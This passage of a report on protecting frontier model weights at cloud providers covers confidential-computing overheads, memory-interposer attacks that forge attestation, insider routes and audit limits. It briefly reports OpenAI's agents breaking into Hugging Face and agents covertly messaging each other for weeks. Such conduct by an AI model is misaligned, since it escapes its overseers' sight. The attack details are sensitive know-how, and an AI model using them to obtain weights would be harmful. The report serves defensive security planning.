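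It is not public which of Anthropic's providers, if any, run Claude this way. Some AI companies sell products based on the method. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one, Model Vault Encrypted, that is designed to hide customers' questions and answers from the company that owns the machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, predicts with about 70 percent confidence that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch similar services by mid-2027. These products mainly protect users' data, but a thief would have to break the same protections to get the weights.

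A signed report may also prove less than a lab expects. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, separates proof of what software a machine is running from proof of who has custody of it. It finds that Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines prove only what software is running. Their report shows that the Intel hardware is genuine and the firmware is as expected, but not that the server is in a Google building. Microsoft signs a statement that ties the machine to Azure, but the processor's report measures a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's operating system. Amazon's signature covers both software and custody.

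Google was reportedly working on a way to link its reports to its own machines, so this comparison may already be out of date. Its main conclusion, that customers on all three clouds still have to trust the operator, is likely to hold for longer.

### How much the protection slows AI chips

Published measurements of methods for keeping weights secret include slowdowns of a few percent and of 40 percent. A few percent would be a modest drawback, but a 40 percent slowdown would probably stop any lab that is short of chips from using the method.

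*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, ETH Zurich, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips processed 4 to 8 percent less text with the protection on. The loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) reported less than 1 percent added delay for long inputs to a model with 32 billion weights. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

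The most detailed test is in Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran each task on the same eight-chip B200 server, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. NVIDIA ran a similar comparison on its B300 chips.

| Hardware | Model and task | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Running language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
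| One B200 | Running Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Running Qwen2.5-72B with improved software | Under 1% in most tests; 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3%; 14% for short answers | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Running Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
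| Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion weights | Each step takes 13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training a model with about 43 billion weights, of which each word uses only a part | Each step takes 11% longer | Asad and Grunseid |

The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chips, and from one AI chip to another. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction the processor sends to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. Bundling the instructions in a simplified test program cut the time per step from 2.4 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

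Software can remove most of this delay, but not the time it takes to encrypt traffic between chips. That encryption mainly slows the stage when the model reads the user's input, so it matters less when the answer is long. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight chips, the slowdown fell from 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048.

NVIDIA sells these chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in the method. But their results for well-configured systems are close to those from ETH Zurich, so an overhead in the low single digits, in percent, seems a fair estimate for running a model. Asad and Grunseid measured only the overhead and assumed that the protection works.

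If the protection used 3 percent of its computing capacity, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on machines would lose the use of about $300 million worth of them. At 13 percent, it would lose the use of $1.3 billion worth. A lab with more demand than its machines can serve would also lose sales.

### Which chips support it, and whether it works for training

NVIDIA has the most complete support for this kind of protection. Its H100 and H200 systems can protect a model spread over eight chips in one server. The B200 and B300 do the same and also encrypt the links between the chips. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 AI chips in a single rack and is in full production, according to NVIDIA. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection in the rack.

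The method is also becoming available in bare-metal rentals. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to companies that build frontier models and run them on several clouds. Lambda, one of Anthropic's smaller providers, says its bare-metal customers can use the server's security chip to check the machine themselves.

There is much less public evidence about Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium than about NVIDIA's chips, which matters because Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged to use gigawatts of them. All the measurements in the table come from NVIDIA chips, and there seem to be no comparable public ones for TPUs or Trainium. Google uses TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025 that processes some phone users' requests in protected areas. But Google owns the model, the chips and the building, so the service doesn't show that a customer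 could keep weights secret from Google. Nitro limits what operators can do on Amazon's Trainium servers, but *Physical integrity* says it does not help against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a workaround for AI chips without built-in protection, which is to let only the protected area on the main processor access the chip. They call this "not airtight", partly because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted.

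It is also unclear whether the method works for training a frontier model. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and they normally send it straight from one chip's memory to the network. Asad and Grunseid note that B200 systems block this direct route when the protection is on, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both machines on a much slower encrypted path. They did not measure how much this slows training, and their training tests used a single server. A new hardware standard, TDISP, could restore the direct route by bringing the network card inside the protected area, but their system did not yet support it.

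A rack of 72 protected chips raises the limit but doesn't remove it, since a training run on 100,000 chips would span nearly 1,400 such racks. The rack helps more with running large models than with training them. A 2-terabyte model is too big for eight B200s, which have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, but it would fit on 72 chips with the same memory each, which would have about 13 terabytes.

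For now, a lab probably has to train its models without this protection, so unencrypted weights will exist wherever it trains. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest securing the training servers as well as possible, encrypting the finished weights, and destroying the unencrypted copy. The lab could also train only at the sites it trusts most and send encrypted weights to the others, so that there are fewer sites where someone could steal unencrypted weights.

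### Three attacks on protected memory

Server processors encrypt data before sending it to the memory modules, removable boards on the motherboard, so that someone who taps the connection can't read it. But Intel and AMD chose a fast kind of encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same output. An observer can therefore recognize repeats and sometimes work out the secret data from them.

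In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this. All of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacks broke Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, and two newer systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham led the work on Battering RAM. Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers developed WireTap, and a team from the same two universities then extended it to current servers in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

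| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Brief access to the motherboard | Less than 45 minutes with the server | About 15 minutes with the server, and control of its operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Products affected | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's protection indirectly |
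| What it exposed | Data in protected memory | A key for signing false attestation reports | Intel keys for signing false reports; secret keys inside an AMD protected machine |

The main surprise was the low cost of the equipment. Earlier work had put it at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Sources differ on how long the TEE.fail attack takes. *Physical integrity* puts it at about 15 minutes, while an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack.

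These teams attacked the memory used by the main processor's protected area. In NVIDIA's current systems, the weights and their key normally pass through that area on the way to the AI chip. None of the experiments copied weights out of an AI chip. The chip's memory is in the same package as its processor, so a board made for an ordinary memory slot can't tap it.

False attestation reports are probably the more serious problem. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. With that key they could make any computer appear protected. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language model application with no protection.

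An attacker could therefore break a server at home, where the data center's guards would have no chance to notice. Suppose a dishonest employee of the provider copied the encrypted weights and connected the attacker's server to the lab's key service. If the key service accepted any machine with a genuine-looking report, it would send that server the key.

Some attacks never require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server chip. A lab can reduce this risk by refusing to send keys to older processors.

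### The chipmakers' reply

Intel said in its 2025 security notice *TEE.fail* that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope despite the new research. AMD takes the same view. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. Chipmakers designed these features for data centers and expected the operator to guard them. That is reasonable for a bank that mainly worries about hackers and other customers. But a lab that uses the technology still has to trust the provider's physical security, although sellers often describe it as protection from the provider itself.

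SL4 calls for protection from physical attack, but Intel and AMD say their processors are not meant to provide it. A lab would therefore not meet SL4 just by switching on confidential computing in an ordinary rented data center.

Software updates fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, which needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Updates can't fix the newer attacks in the same way. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update. Some of its newer processors offer an integrity-checking mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter where data goes, but TEE.fail only has to observe the data.

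Intel once sold consumer processors with stronger memory encryption, which varied with every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it discontinued them partly because the encryption reduced performance. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. A server that a lab rents today may therefore stay vulnerable for as long as the lab uses it.

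### Checking which machine is asking for the key

The main response so far has been to check who owns a machine as well as what it runs. Every recent server processor has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's system, the organization that runs a data center signs a certificate for each of its processors, and the key service compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. A stolen signing key doesn't help an outsider, because the manufacturer's records tie that key to the processor it came from. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

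Intel has a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, which works only with its own processors. AMD can give a registered cloud company a signing key that identifies the company. A group of blockchain projects is trying an approach called Proof of Cloud, in which people visit a site and confirm that particular processors are there.

These checks would stop the attacker with a server at home. A lab could strengthen them by keeping the list of processors itself. Its staff could record each processor's identifier when the provider installs the servers, and the key service could refuse any processor not on the list. The provider would then have to tell the lab whenever it replaced a processor.

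But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. An interposer doesn't change the processor's identifier, so if a technician fitted one to a listed server, the server would pass the check and the lab would still depend on somebody noticing the tampering.

### From a test bench to a guarded hall

The researchers worked on machines they controlled, with nobody trying to stop them. They showed that the attacks are possible but did not test whether someone could carry one out undetected in a working data center.

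*Physical integrity* argues that this attack would be hard to carry out at a large cloud company. Someone would have to get the equipment past armed guards and fingerprint readers, install it and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. KU Leuven's researchers, however, say that maintenance staff could have the necessary access and that the attack can take place "without leaving any trace".

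Both may be right, because an attack that leaves no trace in the server's memory could still leave one in the door records, the camera footage or the lab's own logs. Fitting a board in a memory slot normally requires shutting the server down, and the lab would see it go offline. But servers in a large cluster fail often, and replacing a memory module is a routine repair. A technician with a repair ticket has already passed the guards and has a reason to open the case. The guarded hall therefore protects much better against an intruder than against a bribed technician.

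The difficulty of an attack also depends on how the lab rents the machine. TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system, so in a bare-metal rental a technician would also need to get into the lab's software or replace it. On a virtual machine, the attack would be easier for an insider who could also reach the provider's hypervisor.

An insider might also prefer an attack that doesn't require touching the hardware. *Physical integrity* describes malicious firmware as much harder to notice than an interposer, because one employee with enough access could install it from a desk. Researchers have shown that false startup data from the host machine can expose protected memory, and the post says Google publishes no signed reference values for such data. A lab that put all its effort into monitoring the data hall could miss such an attack.

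There seems to be no published test in which a team tried to install a device like this in a working data center without telling the guards and technicians. A lab could commission one fairly cheaply. With the provider's agreement, testers could install a harmless board in a few servers and measure how long it took for someone to report it. The result would be better evidence than the bench experiments or a description of the guards.

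### Seals, cameras and guards that answer to the lab

A lab could supplement the hardware with controls that the provider doesn't run. These are mostly proposals, with little public evidence of how well they would work around AI servers.

One defense is a tamper-evident rack, with numbered seals on its doors and sensors that record when someone opens a server. The sensors would be most useful if the lab connected them to the key service, which would then withhold the weights' key from an opened server until someone the lab trusted had looked inside. The interposers in these experiments are separate boards between the memory and its slot, so an inspector who knew what to look for would have a good chance of finding one. A state could presumably build something harder to see, and skilled spies can copy seals.

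The sensors also need their own power and connection. If they reported through the server's management controller, which the provider runs, an insider might be able to block their alerts. Legitimate repairs would set them off too, so the lab would need enough inspectors to check alarms quickly and avoid leaving expensive chips idle.

Cameras would give the lab a record of each repair. The lab should own them and send the video directly to its own systems, so that nobody at the provider could replace the footage. Reviewing it seems manageable. A site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If technicians opened each one once a year for an hour, they would produce about 34 hours of footage a day, which five people could watch in full. (The repair rate is only an assumption.)

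The lab could also post its own guards, as RAND advises at SL3. They would have no reason to obey a provider's executive, though an attacker could still bribe them. Keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes about five people, so two such posts at each of 20 buildings would need 200 guards. If each guard cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $30 million. Slowing the chips by 3 percent would cost ten times as much for a lab that spends $10 billion a year on computing.

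The provider's consent is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A cloud company can't easily let one customer film a hall that holds other customers' machines, or let that customer's guards stop its technicians. Both are much easier to allow at single-tenant sites like the ones Anthropic has begun to lease.

In the longer run, chips could detect tampering themselves. *Physical integrity* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, an open hardware project working on chips with no stored signing key. Such a chip would regenerate its key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, and probing the chip would tend to destroy those variations. The signing component alone is a four-year research program, and a complete processor would take longer.

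## Breaches and audits at cloud providers

The best-documented break-in at a lab's cloud provider began in May 2023, when hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts, investigated and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

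### How one key opened almost any mailbox

When someone signs in to an online service, the login system issues a token that grants temporary access. The system signs each token with a secret key, and other services accept any token with a valid signature. A thief who has the key can therefore forge tokens without knowing anyone's password.

Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but the key still worked in 2023, and Microsoft had no alarm for old keys. A separate flaw made the theft much worse. Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments accepted the key, which should have opened only consumer mailboxes.

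The hackers, a group with ties to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, could get into essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They targeted 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts, and their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key could also have given access to some other Microsoft applications. Microsoft is confident that the group used it only for email, so there is no sign that the group targeted OpenAI's models. It is not public whether the key would have worked on the systems that stored those models.

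A forged token could also get a thief past encryption. If a lab keeps its encryption keys in the provider's key service, and that service accepts the token, it will decrypt the weights for the thief. A key service run by the lab, with separate logins, would reject the token.

### A customer noticed first

The State Department discovered the break-in. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when an application read mailboxes in an unusual way. The rule needed a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had. The department called Microsoft on June 16, 2023. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realize that someone was signing tokens with a Microsoft key.

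Other victims struggled to find out what they had lost. The Commerce Department asked Microsoft for its internal logs and received only some of them. Much of the detailed log history did not exist, because Microsoft had not collected it for customers without the premium license. A lab that suspected a theft at its provider could face the same problem. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires CoreWeave to preserve evidence, but this would not help if CoreWeave had never recorded the relevant activity.

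Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses but never found out how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it said publicly that they had probably got it from a file left behind by a crashed program. It soon realized it had no evidence that the file contained the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

Microsoft also suspects a link to a 2021 break-in, again without direct evidence. After buying Affirmed Networks in 2020, Microsoft gave one of that company's engineers access to its network from a device that Storm-0558 had already infected. If the group took the key then, it had it for about two years before anyone noticed.

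### What the board concluded

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its strongest evidence is that other large providers had protections Microsoft lacked. Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can recognize a forgery. Amazon's system signs each request in a way that authorizes only one specific action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so a stolen key would expose only one customer.

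Google redesigned its login system after hackers broke into it in 2009, in a campaign that Google has since linked to Storm-0558. Hyperscalers therefore differ in how well they defend against the same attacker, and a lab can't assume that a large provider is secure. The comparison covers only login systems, so it is little help in judging guards or repair crews. The board also learned about the other companies' protections largely from the companies themselves.

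The board recommends that providers log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, and give customers the logs at no extra charge. With these logs, a lab could see some of the activity that only its provider sees today.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft launched a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Two months later it disclosed another break-in, by hackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers read Microsoft employees' email and got into some of the company's source code and internal systems.

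Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the repair effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. *Securing our future* (2026), an update from July, reports that phishing-resistant login methods cover 99.97 percent of Microsoft's user-device pairs. Microsoft has also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and shut down 1.4 million unused applications. A measure that keeps logins for one part of its network from working in another is 98.7 percent complete.

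These are real improvements, but an attacker may need only one path through the remaining 1.3 percent. More than two and a half years after the program began, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three security objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The headline figures concern logins, networks and software, so they are weak evidence about who can physically open a server.

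They also come from Microsoft itself. In Joyce (2024), *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Robert Joyce credits the company with significant effort to improve its basic security. But the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the group that wrote the report could not return to check the repairs.

### Later incidents, by what failed

Some later breaches began in a provider's own systems. Oracle publicly denied a breach of Oracle Cloud, then told customers in April 2025 that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers. It said the servers had never been part of its current cloud. In July 2025 a hacker put instructions to delete users' files into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, but Amazon said an error kept the instructions from running. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes 16 days of unauthorized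 activity at Brev, an NVIDIA service for renting AI machines. The intruders may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines, but NVIDIA found no evidence that anyone misused the keys.

The clearest case involving staff is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Ding of stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding would seem to be at work while in China. Entry records like these can't prove who used a badge.

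*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes an attack on a cloud company that hosted research machines for Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals reached the machines through the cloud company, ran their own program there, and took datasets and other AI-related data. It was the second breach at Fireworks in October.

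The breach also exposed data belonging to customers of Notion, an office software company that used Fireworks. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers read chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces. A lab that vets its provider could likewise lose data through a subcontractor it has never dealt with.

Customers make mistakes too. In January 2025 the security firm Halcyon described criminals who used Amazon customers' stolen passwords and keys to encrypt the customers' files and demand a ransom, although Amazon's storage had worked as designed. Labs have similar weaknesses. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covers a break-in at OpenAI by three researchers from a small Indian firm. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, says the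 break-in was part of a bug-hunting program.

There seems to be no public case of someone stealing a frontier lab's weights from a cloud provider. RAND counted two leaks, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, and both reportedly came from people who had permission to hold the files.

### Tests of specialist GPU clouds

Breach reports cover only breaches that someone discovered, so deliberate tests are a useful addition. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests of 25 specialist GPU clouds between April and July 2026. They work with SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the industry. They rented machines as ordinary customers and looked for flaws that were already public, some for more than three years.

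At some providers, SemiAnalysis could see who else was using the system, escape from its own share of a server, or read other customers' data. One provider's monitoring page used a key that could fetch the logs of every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At another, SemiAnalysis used a second account of its own as the victim to show that one customer could run programs on another customer's machines. The providers fixed the faults after SemiAnalysis reported them.

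The article doesn't name the providers with the worst failures, so it is unclear whether any of them holds a frontier lab's weights. Most of the failures involved customers sharing machines or control software. Labs avoid many of these problems because, as Nanos and colleagues note, they rent bare-metal servers and generally limit the provider's staff to read-only access.

One of the problems does affect bare-metal rentals. Many AI servers have a network card with its own small computer, which helps keep customers apart. If the provider leaves NVIDIA's card in its default mode, a customer with full control of the server can replace the card's software. Wiping the server's disks doesn't remove the change, so the next customer could get a card that an attacker had altered. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server with this vulnerability. A lab can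 avoid the problem by renting new machines or by having the provider reinstall the card's software before handover.

Hyperscalers did not get perfect results either. Microsoft's Azure failed a check for the minimum NVIDIA driver version, although that is much less serious than exposing another customer's data.

### What audits test

A SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit should catch some of these faults, such as outdated software or missing network separation. How much the audit covers depends on the provider's choices.

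In an audit for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor examines the products and buildings that the provider includes in its system description. The provider can leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the landlord that employs the guards, if the report discloses the omission. The report also lists controls that customers must run themselves. The auditor tests samples, for example by checking that someone approved each of 25 repair tickets, and lists any exceptions. The provider pays for the audit and usually shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

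Sampling detects frequent violations much better than it detects a single one. Suppose technicians handle 5,000 repairs in a year and the auditor checks 25. If 1 percent of the repairs lacked approval, the auditor would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one. If a bribed technician made one improper visit, the auditor would have a 0.5 percent chance of checking it, and even then the paperwork might look normal.

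An ISO 27001 certificate covers only what the company has put in scope. A lab that relies on a provider's certificate should therefore confirm that the scope includes the building where the weights are stored, and read the list of controls that the provider left out.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker to stop | None specified | None specified; the provider assesses its own risks | Ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million; insiders | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million and state resources |
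| Entry to the machines | Authorized people only; the provider chooses the method | Controls the provider selects and justifies | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; frequent sweeps | A separate room; no way in for one or two people without further approval |
| Evidence | Samples from a period of months | A full audit, then yearly checks | Expert judgment | Expert judgment |

The Microsoft case shows that an audited company can miss something basic. Microsoft had SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification for its main cloud services in 2023, and US agencies had additional security rules for the clouds they used. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the government's rules did not consistently require sound management of signing keys. The stolen key also belonged to the consumer login system, which an audit of the business service might not have covered. Microsoft now says security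 foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

### Assessments of the labs

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used RAND's scale. Two people familiar with the matter said that both labs were at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3.

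Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments and said that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That objection is fair, because outsiders can miss secret defenses and weaknesses. But the rating is close to what Anthropic says about its ASL-3 protections.

Reviewers who had no access to Anthropic's systems probably did not inspect Amazon's or CoreWeave's buildings either. There seems to be no published assessment of how well a partner's site protects a lab's weights. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro is probably the closest, but it covered only the design. A provider may have let a lab's own inspectors in, but if so, the results are confidential.

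### Better defenses and wider reach

The incidents support two opposite views of large providers. One is that they are safer because they can afford defenses that small firms can't. Google rebuilt its login system after one serious attack, and Microsoft could assign thousands of engineers to repairs. Microsoft says it has more than 350 automatic detections for suspicious behavior, more than 100 of them added in the past year. By contrast, some of the specialist clouds left publicly known flaws unfixed for years.

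The opposing view is that large providers attract the best attackers, and that a single failure affects far more customers. Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000, and investigators link it to attacks on Google in 2009 and the security company RSA in 2011. When it obtained a Microsoft key, it could reach accounts all over the world, whereas ordinary faults at a small cloud would expose only that cloud's customers.

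For model weights, the second view's argument about reach is stronger than its argument about attraction. A state has little reason to attack a small cloud that hosts ordinary businesses, but it has more reason once that cloud holds a copy of Claude. The small provider must then defend against some of the same attackers as Amazon with a much smaller security team. A large provider therefore seems safer against criminals and opportunistic hackers. Whether it is safer against a state is less clear and depends on how much of the provider's shared login system could reach the weights.

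### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

The State Department caught Storm-0558 because the group used the stolen key on the department's own mailboxes. Someone who steals model weights doesn't have to return to the provider's systems, because they can run the model on their own machines, where neither the lab nor the provider would see anything unusual.

A thief could also finish copying a model before anyone noticed. Copying a 2-terabyte model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 4.4 hours, while Storm-0558 read email for at least a month before the first alert. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Nanos and colleagues report that the intrusion lasted about four days before Hugging Face contained it. They also report that agents inside OpenAI had been leaving each other messages on an internal server for more than seven weeks before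 the company found them. Limiting transfers to 10 megabits per second would stretch the copy to 18.5 days, which would have left enough time to stop a theft in the Hugging Face case but not in the other two. A transfer of that size might set off an alarm sooner than reading email does, if someone is watching for it.

Even a lab that discovered a theft might keep it secret to protect an investigation or its share price. Many of RAND's experts said that most of the top state attacks are never made public.

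As an illustration, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that someone has already stolen a frontier lab's weights. Hearing of no such theft should lower that estimate to about 26 percent if thefts become public 20 percent of the time, and to about 8 percent if they become public 80 percent of the time. The higher rate may apply to thefts by activists or criminals, who would probably publish or sell the weights. The lower rate is closer to what RAND's experts describe for states, which have good reason to keep a stolen model secret.
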